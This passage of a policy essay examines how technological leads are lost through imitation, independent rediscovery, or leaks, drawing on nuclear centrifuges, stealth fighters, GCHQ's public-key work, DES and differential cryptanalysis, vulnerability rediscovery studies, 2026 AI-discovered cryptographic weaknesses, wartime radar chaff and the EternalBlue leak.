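The main objection is that the followers succeeded. When MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote, every country's first test seemed to have worked, and Britain's was the only well-documented programme that had had much personal contact with an earlier design team. North Korea did worse in 2006, when its first test released less than a kiloton, although it had told China to expect about four. Livermore also failed at first, despite full access to the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first bomb, in 1953, was so weak that it left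 the test tower standing. But the design was unusual, so the failure may have had more to do with ambition than with missing skill. The Nth Country Experiment also suggests that newcomers could get a long way on paper. The dates in the table do not settle the matter because they include the time each country needed to produce its fissile material, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede.

The evidence suggests that a lack of skill makes a bomb slower and more expensive to build, but not that it can stop a state that has the material and is willing to pay. It is less clear whether it would stop a small group that had bought or stolen the material, since no such group is known to have tried.

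Allison and Herzog expect language models to lower this barrier by guiding inexperienced staff through the work, but they add that the models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. Such advice would presumably help more with calculations than with recognising a clean metal surface.

### How the centrifuge became easy

A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins uranium in the form of a gas, uranium hexafluoride. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, press harder against the wall, so the gas nearer the middle contains a little more uranium-235. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the size of this effect as

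$$\alpha_0 = \exp\left(\frac{\Delta M\, v^2}{2RT}\right)$$

where $\Delta M$ is the difference in molecular weight, $v$ the speed of the cylinder's wall, $R$ the gas constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature and 400 metres per second the result is about 1.10, or a 10 per cent difference between the middle and the wall. Because the speed enters as a square, a faster machine is much better. A circulating flow inside the cylinder increases the separation further, and whole machines typically reach a factor $\alpha$ of 1.2 to 1.5. Gaseous diffusion, an older method that pushes the gas through porous barriers, never gets above 1.004.

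That difference matters enormously once machines work in series. To get from natural uranium (0.7 per cent uranium-235) to weapons material (about 90 per cent), the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 has to rise about 1,250 times. In an ideal arrangement each stage multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the number of stages is

$$n = \frac{2\ln 1250}{\ln \alpha}$$

With a factor of 1.5, this gives about 35 stages, and with 1.004, about 3,600. Each stage may contain many machines, but a centrifuge plant can still be small enough to be hidden in an ordinary industrial building. It uses around 160 watts per square metre, about as much as a canteen, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant.

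The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges and failed because nobody could make bearings that survived the speed. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, later introduced a reliable bearing. American intelligence agents intercepted him after his release in 1956, and he eventually agreed to repeat his work at the University of Virginia. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, American experts estimated that even a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt could build a centrifuge plant in about eight years with help from a more advanced country. In 1960 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff recommended keeping the technology secret.

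Kemp's study suggests that secrecy delayed the spread of centrifuges by a decade or two. Kemp interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, and concluded that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with very modest technical resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014); Jenkins puts the number that obtained them without outside help at thirteen. In a passage in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million. The basic centrifuge had changed little since the 1960s, but ordinary manufacturing had improved almost everywhere.

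But the countries that caused most alarm had outside help. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch enrichment company, when India tested a nuclear device in 1974. He copied centrifuge blueprints, took them home and used his European contacts to build the plant that supplied Pakistan's first bomb. He later sold old parts and blueprints on the black market. Iran received its first delivery in 1987 and kept its programme secret for about fifteen years. Libya also bought from Khan, but later agreed to dismantle its programme. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a trap, and its own effort floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped.

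Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and depended on foreign suppliers, often illicit ones, according to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*. Kemp found that many other countries managed alone, and these findings can both be true. The countries most able to build centrifuges alone tended to have little need for a bomb, while those that badly wanted one often needed help because they were less able or too hurried. In that case, export controls affect the countries that matter most, even if they would not stop a patient and competent one. Kemp accepts that controls can slow a programme down and keep better centrifuges out of reach. He also thinks that running a research and development programme at all is still hard. Libya made no real progress even with Khan's parts and blueprints.

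### Money and reorganisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz made organisation central to his "adoption-capacity theory" in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that two factors predict who adopts a military innovation and how fast. The first is its financial cost, which depends on the unit price and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The second is how much an armed force must change its training, careers and habits to use it. Old organisations that have always done their job in one way find these changes harder than young ones that experiment.

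If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich countries are likely to adopt it quickly. If it is cheap but disruptive, newcomers may overtake established powers. If it is both expensive and disruptive, it is likely to remain limited to a few countries for a long time.

Aircraft carriers belong in that last group. Britain completed HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, but the ship alone did not give it a lasting lead. For most of the next twenty years the Royal Air Force, not the navy, controlled Britain's naval aircraft, and many admirals still expected battleships to decide the next war. The United States and Japan did more to reorganise. In 1926 Congress reserved the command of carriers for officers qualified in aviation, and by December 1941 Japan could send six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor. China commissioned its first carrier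 in 2012, 94 years after Argus, and had to train pilots and deck crews for work that its navy had never done. The newest American carriers cost about $13 billion each, without aircraft.

Armed drones spread far more quickly. American forces began firing missiles from Predator drones in Afghanistan in 2001. By early 2017 the Islamic State, a jihadist group without an aircraft industry, was dropping grenades on Iraqi troops from small consumer drones. China and Turkey meanwhile sold larger armed drones to many governments. Hobby sales had already funded the motors, cameras and batteries in the small drones, and a group could use them without reorganising itself. Allison and Herzog mention that drone-racing enthusiasts became the nucleus of Ukraine's military drone operations.

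The comparison fits the theory well, but the fit may be partly misleading. Few countries need to fight far from home, so many that could afford a carrier never wanted one, and their absence from the list is not evidence about cost or habits. Horowitz partly allows for this, since in his theory states can also respond to an innovation by finding an ally or a countermeasure. An organisation's flexibility is also harder to measure than the price of a ship, and an observer who already knows which navy succeeded may judge it flexible for that reason.

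### Why a stealth fighter is harder to copy than a battleship

The small drones are relatively simple military technology. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that advanced modern weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. This contradicts what many scholars had assumed, that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leader's research without paying for it.

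Its historical comparison is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made older ones obsolete when it entered service in 1906. Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. The American F-22, a stealth fighter that radar has difficulty detecting, entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed 12 years later, in 2017, and its early versions used Russian engines.

One reason is that parts affect each other. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that could interfere, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Most never cause trouble, but engineers have to find the ones that do, often by testing. Tolerances are also tighter. In The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli write that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. At that rate per flight, an air force flying 100 missions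 a day would average one engine failure every ten days. China has struggled with engines even for the J-15, an older-generation fighter.

Spies can steal drawings of an engine, but much of the skill needed to make it reliable is tacit. Writing in War on the Rocks about advanced drones, Gilli and Gilli quote the former American defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

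Robert Farley agreed with much of the argument but replied that it neglected law and trade. He wrote in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that governments impose export controls because the technical barriers are not high enough by themselves. Those controls and intellectual property law, rather than complexity, may therefore explain some of China's delay. Countries can also buy advanced weapons without copying them, as China did with Russian engines.

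Evidence suggests that copying also helped. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the USCC, an American congressional commission, attributed China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to foreign technology, some of it obtained by espionage. It described missiles as one of the few areas in which China's own applied research was already good enough. That exception matters because a country that cannot match American fighters may still be able to destroy the runways and carriers they use.

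By 2021 China was also displaying J-20s with Chinese engines. This is consistent with Gilli and Gilli, who argued that imitation is slow and costly, not impossible. But it means that complexity gave the United States a lead of only a decade or two in this case, which is shorter than the word "superiority" may suggest. The case also covers only one pair of rivals and one of the hardest products to manufacture.

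### Why competitors in ordinary markets arrived sooner

Agarwal and Gort found the opposite trend among commercial products, with the average wait for the first competitors shrinking from decades to a few years. An earlier study of product markets, Agarwal (1998), reconstructed such histories by counting the firms listed each year in the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, a trade directory. Agarwal and Gort's 46 products are spread over a century, with only a few in any one period, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact averages.

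Part of the disagreement with Gilli and Gilli is about what counts as catching up. Agarwal and Gort measure the time until a competitor enters the market, which it does as soon as it sells its own version of the product, even a bad one. By that measure, China would have caught up in stealth fighters when its first J-20 entered service, however poor the engines were. Gilli and Gilli ask when the follower's product is as good as the leader's. A country or firm can therefore enter a field early and remain behind for decades.

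Followers also differed in their access to skilled people, equipment and parts. An American manufacturer in the 1970s could hire a competitor's engineers, buy the same machine tools and order parts from the same suppliers. No government tried to stop this, although patents sometimes blocked it. China could do much less of this with American jet engines, because the knowledge stayed inside a few firms and export controls covered much of the equipment. Easier movement of people and parts would help followers catch up sooner in ordinary markets, but it would do little for a rival with no access to either.

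Products can also move from the hard group to the easy one. In 1945 the best engineers in the United States could not build a centrifuge that kept running. Forty years later the tools to make a basic one were within reach of many developing countries, because the basic design had stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. Makers of fighter engines, by contrast, keep improving their designs, so a country that learns to build a twenty-year-old engine is still well behind them.

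## Independent rediscovery: secret cryptography found again in the open

A mathematician can reproduce a secret idea without knowing that the secret exists, and without the factories, special alloys and experienced people that a country needs to copy a jet engine. Two cryptographic discoveries of the 1970s show how long secrecy alone can protect a lead. Both are easy to date because people who had kept the secrets later published what they had known and when.

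### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, the setting that locks and unlocks the code. Armed forces had to deliver such keys in enormous quantities. James Ellis, a cryptographer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, assumed like his colleagues that sharing a key was unavoidable, until he came across a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. It proposed that a person receiving a phone call should add noise to the line and subtract it at his own end. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the two speakers needed no shared secret, since the receiver knew what noise he had added.

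In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work in the same way. He proved in a few minutes that it could in theory, and set out the proof in an internal report in January 1970. The proof relied on tables too large to build, and Ellis left finding a practical version to colleagues who knew more number theory. Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. Malcolm Williamson described a different method in January 1974 and later simplified it.

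Academic researchers knew nothing of this work. In June 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea at a conference. That November they published a method, almost identical to Williamson's simplified one, for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced the RSA scheme, named after their initials. Ellis calls the differences between RSA and Cocks's scheme superficial.

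RSA works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard if they are large. Suppose that a bank wants customers to send it coded numbers:

1. The bank picks two primes, 5 and 11, and keeps them secret. It publishes their product, 55, and a second number, 3.
2. A customer who wants to send the number 4 raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and divides by 55. The remainder is 9, and the customer sends that.
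3. The bank has a private number, 7. It raises 9 to the power 7, which gives 4,782,969, and divides by 55. The remainder is 4, the original message.

To find its private number, the bank subtracted 1 from each prime, which gave 4 and 10. The smallest number divisible by both is 20. The bank chose 7 because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 9, but has to split 55 into its primes to work out the 7. That is easy with 55, but real keys often use products of more than 600 digits.

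GCHQ was therefore ahead by more than six years on the general idea and about three and a half years on a working scheme, but it got very little out of either. In December 1977, almost eight years after his proof, Ellis wrote in an internal document that the agency was now considering possible applications. By then the academics had caught up and added the idea of digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message.

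*The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that the agency acknowledged the work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis's death. By then it had kept the work secret for twenty years after losing its lead. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that the British had made the same invention in parallel. Ellis explained that government cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it can bring no further benefit. An agency that follows this rule has no reason to hurry, which is one more reason to suspect that other such leads remain unknown.

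### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM designed a cipher that became an American national standard in 1977, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, had advised IBM, and many people suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in the cipher for the agency to use.

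Don Coppersmith, a member of the team, gave the reasons twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He wrote that the team knew by 1974 of a powerful way to break ciphers, which it called the "T attack". Outsiders later named it differential cryptanalysis.

The method compares pairs of messages. A very simple cipher might add a secret number to each message. If the secret number is 40, the messages 12 and 17 become 52 and 57. An attacker who sees 52 and 57 cannot tell what the messages were, but can tell that they differ by 5, because adding the same number to both leaves their difference unchanged. DES mixes in its key by a slightly different operation, but the key still cancels out of the difference.

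To stop this, DES also passes the data through eight lookup tables, known as S-boxes, in each of 16 rounds. Each S-box turns six bits into four. After an S-box, the attacker no longer knows the difference for certain, but some differences are more likely than others. For one input difference in the first S-box, a single output difference comes up in 8 of the 32 possible pairs, while an even spread over all 16 output differences would give it 2. The attacker traces a likely chain of differences through the cipher, has the target machine encrypt a vast number of message pairs, and looks for a pair that comes out as predicted, which reveals part of the key.

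IBM's team used its knowledge of this attack to choose the S-boxes. One rule was that no output difference could come from more than 8 of the 32 pairs, so each S-box that a chain of differences passes through cuts the attacker's chance of success to a quarter or less. Other rules made small differences spread to more S-boxes in the next round. The attacker's most promising remaining chains affect three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round, and the designers chose tables that let even the best of these chains through such a round only once in 234 tries. An attacker needs this to happen six times in a row, so the attack takes about 234 to the sixth power, or 160 trillion, messages.

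*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA), describes the attack as it became known to the public. The two had worked on it since 1988 and began publishing their results in 1990. They too estimated that breaking DES would take about 160 trillion messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted by the victim's own machine. Coppersmith considered the attack infeasible because that is about 1,300 terabytes of text. IBM had in effect patched DES against it about sixteen years before the public learned of it.

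Coppersmith writes that IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have weakened an American advantage over other countries. According to an encyclopaedia article on the *Data Encryption Standard*, the journalist Steven Levy says that the NSA asked IBM to keep the secret. Neither account establishes when the NSA first knew of the method. If it knew before 1974, its lead was longer than sixteen years. The secrecy also fed the suspicion of a hidden weakness and left designers elsewhere to build ciphers that the attack could break.

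### Why one secret lasted about three years and the other about sixteen

The two leads began within about a year of each other, and the same small community of academic cryptographers ended both, so the number of outsiders working on cryptography cannot by itself explain the difference between them.

Demand probably explains some of it. Any organisation that wanted to link many computers securely would soon run into the problem of delivering keys, so outsiders had a reason to look for a solution. They had less reason to look for a general way of breaking ciphers, because they had few published ciphers to try it on.

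The design of DES may also have hidden the attack. DES was the obvious target for academics, but IBM had built it to resist this method. A researcher who found the method around 1980 and tried it on DES would have had poor results and might have dropped it. The public discovery began with FEAL, a weaker cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1988 Bert den Boer broke a short version of FEAL by comparing related messages. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without revealing how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Several people had reached much the same idea within about two years, after at least fourteen years without a public discovery.

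Hellman and colleagues studied the published S-boxes in 1976 and recovered several of IBM's design rules, but no outsider seems to have worked out what the rules were for. Even people who know a secret exists and have a product made with it may need years to discover it.

Neither GCHQ nor IBM was ahead in everything. GCHQ did not anticipate the public-key schemes based on the "knapsack problem", although these turned out to be weak. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui found linear cryptanalysis, an attack on DES that needs less text than differential cryptanalysis. IBM's design rules gave some protection against it, but Coppersmith could not recall any rule aimed at the full form of the attack, and he listed a stricter rule that would have worked better.

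### A simple model of rediscovery

Suppose that every secret of a certain kind has the same chance $p$ each year that someone else finds it, however old it is. The share of secrets that are still exclusive after $t$ years is then

$$S(t) = (1-p)^t$$

With 100 secrets and a yearly chance of 10 per cent, 90 are left after one year, 81 after two and about 73 after three. The half-life, the time until half of them are gone, is

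$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which gives between six and seven years in this example.

Under this model, two cases are weak evidence. If two secrets have the same yearly chance of rediscovery, one will last at least five times as long as the other about a third of the time. The gap between three years and sixteen could therefore be mostly luck, even though the explanations above sound reasonable.

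### Two estimates for software vulnerabilities

Governments need an estimate of $p$ when they decide whether to keep a vulnerability for spying or report it to the software's maker. If others are unlikely to find it, keeping it secret puts the public at little risk. Two American studies tried to measure the rate in 2017, using very different data.

The first, from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the records of a private group that found vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them. RAND code-named the group BUSBY and treated it as a stand-in for a government agency. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016. The researchers divided the period into intervals and, at the end of each, counted how many of the group's secrets someone else had found and made public. They removed those before counting again for the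 next interval. The median share found and made public was 5.7 per cent for one-year intervals and 0.87 per cent for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40 per cent. A separate calculation put the average life of a zero-day at 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, searched the public records of four software projects for vulnerabilities that two different parties had reported. They counted only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where they also counted some of medium severity.

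| Software | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phones) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from an October 2017 revision. Schneier (2017) announced the original version that July in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*. That version estimated 15 to 20 per cent a year, a range people still quote. The rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points when the researchers removed false duplicates, such as flaws that Google's testing software had reported twice.

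The table below applies the model to the rates. The last column is for a hypothetical agency that holds 50 secret vulnerabilities and wants to keep all of them for a year.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Half-life | Chance that all 50 last a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 12 years | 5% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, revised) | 5 years | 0.1% |
| 20% (top of their original range) | 3 years | 0.001% |

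Even at the lowest rate, the agency should expect others to find about three of the 50 vulnerabilities in a year. They will almost certainly find some of any large stock, even though a single vulnerability can be fairly safe.

The gap between the studies is smaller than it looks. If a constant yearly chance of rediscovery produced RAND's average life of 6.9 years, that chance would be about 13.5 per cent, and the half-life would be about five years. Herr and colleagues found a very similar yearly rate. RAND's 5.7 per cent is lower partly because each yearly count includes vulnerabilities that the group had found only weeks or months before, which others had had little time to find. It is also a median, so a few years with high rates barely affect it. The average life, in turn, may be shortened by secrets that became public for reasons other than rediscovery. Even so, the popular reading of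 the RAND study, that half of all secrets last twelve years, probably overstates how long they last.

Herr and colleagues had reason to think their own figure was too low. Nobody gains much by reporting a flaw again once a patch is out, so the records mostly cover the short period before the patch. They also have gaps. For example, two parties found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. On the other hand, the flaws people report to Google may be easier to find than those an intelligence agency would choose to keep. Data from Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for finding flaws, are consistent with this, since people rediscovered its most severe class of flaws less often than the next two classes.

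The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither study could detect a rival who finds a vulnerability and keeps it secret. RAND compared one private collection with public knowledge, and Herr and colleagues compared reports that people had chosen to make. But as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, critics of government secrecy are mainly worried about whether an adversary knows of the same flaw. Theft and leaks also end some leads without any rediscovery.

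The assumption of a constant chance of rediscovery is also doubtful. In the Chrome and Android data, more than 60 per cent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The short period before a patch accounts for some of that, but a mixture of easy and hard flaws would have the same effect. If a holder has 20 easy flaws, each with a 60 per cent chance of rediscovery per year, and 80 hard ones, each with a 3 per cent chance, it loses about 14 per cent of the stock in the first year but only about 3 per cent of what remains in the fifth, because nearly all the easy ones have gone by then. An old secret may therefore be safer than a new one, until a new method of searching makes the hard flaws easy to find.

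### Why AI may have raised the rate

Since early 2026, software maintainers have reported a change of that kind. Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. In a comment reposted by Willison (2026), he wrote that by April 2026 the security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, most of them correct, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He added that the list was receiving duplicates every day, with two people finding the same flaw using similar tools, and that this had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, also complained about duplicates from AI users, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*.

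Two people using the same AI model are less independent than two people with different training and habits, because they may ask similar questions about the same code and get similar answers. Filippo Valsorda, who formerly led the security team of the programming language Go, used to teach new members that confidential reports deserved special treatment. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he concludes that keeping a reported flaw confidential matters much less than it used to, because attackers can ask their own model.

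Measurements support a weaker version of this claim. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares an AI system with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. Google uses both on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In six months the AI system found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with an overlap of 25 per cent. In experiments on flaws from earlier years, the overlap was about 60 per cent. These are not yearly rates, and both tools were searching the same small piece of software. But if two such different methods overlap this much, two similar AI models might overlap more.

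Weaker models can also repeat some of what stronger ones have found. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten models below the frontier code in which AI systems had already found real vulnerabilities. Running a model four times instead of once uncovered 12 to 20 more vulnerabilities on average, and spreading the runs over different models helped further. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, nearly all in JavaScript or PHP, two languages common on websites. Another 11 flaws were missed by every model, nine of them in C, an older language used to write many operating systems.

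*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), a smaller test, gave other models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 one and the open-weight model Kimi K2 none. The sample is small, and a bigger search budget might have changed the result. Still, Valsorda's claim that anyone can get the same results seems truer of websites than of operating systems.

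A constant yearly chance of rediscovery fits this situation badly. If only one developer's model can find a certain class of flaws, the chance may stay near zero for months. When a rival releases a model of similar skill, many of the same flaws may be found within weeks. An agency with 50 such secrets could then lose most of them at once, rather than one by one as under a constant chance. A chance of 20 per cent a month instead of a year would cut the half-life from three years to three months, though this figure is only illustrative because nobody has measured a monthly rate for AI.

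### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026

In 2026 AI also began to find weaknesses in cryptography itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published the details.

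On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the methods have. The companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public.

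They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened the security of their strongest models. Both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping users develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

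American officials had already issued two notices on 2 December that differed in tone. The NSA and two other federal bodies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice described the discoveries as a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The notices need not contradict each other, since a weakness can be serious for state secrets long before ordinary criminals can use it.

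The NSA advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Quantum computers could one day break RSA and the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, so NIST, the American standards agency, chose newer methods that should withstand them. These methods rest on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching their systems several years from now, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. In July, in a comment that Willison reposted, the cryptographer Matthew Green had already called the transition a perfect time for AI to become good at breaking codes. Many proposed standards, like HAWK, were still under consideration, and Green hoped that testing by AI would give cryptographers real confidence in the mathematical problems behind the new methods.

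The companies have not disclosed whether they found the same weakness. If they did, the second company rediscovered it within months at most, compared with three years for RSA. If they found different ones, this shows only that two developers reached a similar level of skill at about the same time. In either case, the companies were less independent than GCHQ and Stanford, since they build similar models and draw on the same published research.

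The announcement also gives followers some help. They now know that there is something to find, that it lies in the mathematics rather than in someone's programming, and that the post-quantum standards are the wrong place to look. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union knew that a bomb worked but still faced years of mining and reactor building. A rival AI developer needs a good enough model and the computing power to run it. The companies acknowledge that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

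Staying silent would also have been risky, because a mathematical weakness cannot be patched quickly. IBM could strengthen DES before anyone used it, but the methods at issue in 2026 already protect systems everywhere, and each owner has to replace them. The companies gave themselves about seven months. If the chance of rediscovery is 20 per cent a year, a rival has about a 12 per cent chance of finding the weaknesses in that time. At 20 per cent a month, the chance is about 79 per cent. Organisations that take several years to switch face a higher risk at either rate. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, switching will not protect messages that a rival has already recorded.

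## Capture, leak and theft: cyber weapons that reached others

GCHQ and IBM lost their leads to people who had never seen their secret work. A holder can also lose its lead when a rival obtains the technology by examining a weapon after an attack, reading a leak or paying an insider for a copy. Cyber weapons are especially easy to lose this way because an attacker usually has to send an exploit to the victim's computer, where the victim may record it, and a copied exploit works as well as the original. Air forces had a similar problem with strips of foil in the Second World War.

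### Foil strips and radar

Engineers in Britain and Germany separately worked out that aircraft could blind enemy radar by dropping strips of metal foil. Radar detects aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. A strip about half a wavelength long reflects the waves strongly, so a cloud of falling strips hides the aircraft among false echoes. The German Würzburg sets, which directed guns and night fighters, used a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so the British made their strips about 27 centimetres long. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them Düppel, but they are now known as chaff.

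Britain had Window, its radar-jamming strips, ready in 1942 but held it back for more than a year. Anyone who picked the strips up from a field could see what they were for, and the Luftwaffe, the German air force, could then have used them against British radar. Germany already had the same idea, and its leaders had the same worry. Hermann Göring, who commanded the Luftwaffe, imposed such secrecy on the research that German engineers did little work on a defence.

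By the summer of 1943 German night fighters were shooting down large numbers of British bombers, so Britain had more to gain from Window. It also had less to fear from Germany copying it, because Germany had sent most of its own bombers to Russia and the Mediterranean, and Britain was getting new radar that the strips affected less. Commanders did not want the Germans to copy Window during the Allied landings in Sicily, so Churchill approved it only after the troops had landed, in July. On the night of 24 July nearly 800 bombers attacked Hamburg under cover of the strips. Only 12 failed to return, or 1.5 per cent of the force, compared with about 6 per cent on earlier raids on the city. The bombing of Hamburg that summer killed up to 41,000 people.

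The advantage faded within months. The Luftwaffe sent up single-seat fighters whose pilots looked for bombers by searchlight, and German engineers modified their radar to separate moving aircraft from drifting foil. A new night-fighter radar used much longer waves, for which the strips were the wrong size. British losses in the raids on Berlin that winter were back to around 5 per cent.

The Luftwaffe also began dropping its own strips over England in October, as the British had feared, but it had too few bombers left to do much with them. The British therefore had better reason to hold Window back in 1942, when German bombers were a greater threat, than in early 1943. Withholding it could not have kept the idea exclusive, because Japan's navy invented its own version and was using it in the Solomon Islands by mid-1943.

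### "Nobody but us"

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and also helps to protect American ones, which often run the same software. A flaw that the agency keeps secret for spying therefore stays open in American banks and hospitals too. Its officials handled this conflict with the idea of "nobody but us", or NOBUS, which holds that a vulnerability is fairly safe to keep if only the NSA can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former director, said in 2013 that the agency would not feel obliged to get an encryption weakness fixed if, for example, exploiting it took four acres of supercomputers.

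When a weakness takes acres of supercomputers to exploit, a rival who learns of it still has to build the machines, just as a rival who wanted the bomb still had to obtain scarce uranium. Flaws in Windows rarely have this protection. Anyone with the exploit can run it from an ordinary laptop, so it stays exclusive only while nobody else finds the flaw or obtains a copy of the exploit. Rediscovery rates such as RAND's help estimate how likely others are to find the flaw, but not how likely someone is to steal the exploit.

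### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. It let an intruder take control of a vulnerable computer without the user doing anything. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and gathered an extraordinary amount of intelligence with it. Some officials had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

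| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2016 | A Chinese group attacks a target in Hong Kong with a version of an NSA tool |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers, an unidentified group, begin publishing NSA tools |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches the flaw that EternalBlue exploits |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya begins to spread |

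The Chinese group in the first row is Buckeye, which researchers have linked to China's Ministry of State Security, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Used NSA Tool a Year Before Shadow Brokers Leak*. According to Symantec's *Buckeye*, the security company discovered only later that the group had been using a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an intruder hidden access to a computer, and an exploit for a flaw that two other NSA tools also used. Symantec did not find that Buckeye had EternalBlue itself, but the NSA had already lost exclusive use of closely related tools a year before the leak.

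Symantec does not know how Buckeye got the tools, but thinks the group may have rebuilt them from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Buckeye never used the program that NSA operators had for controlling these tools, which suggests it had only a few pieces. A badly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider could also explain the evidence, but Symantec considers both less likely. Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers* reproduces a statement in which Symantec called Buckeye the first group it had seen recover unknown exploits from an attack on itself and use them against others.

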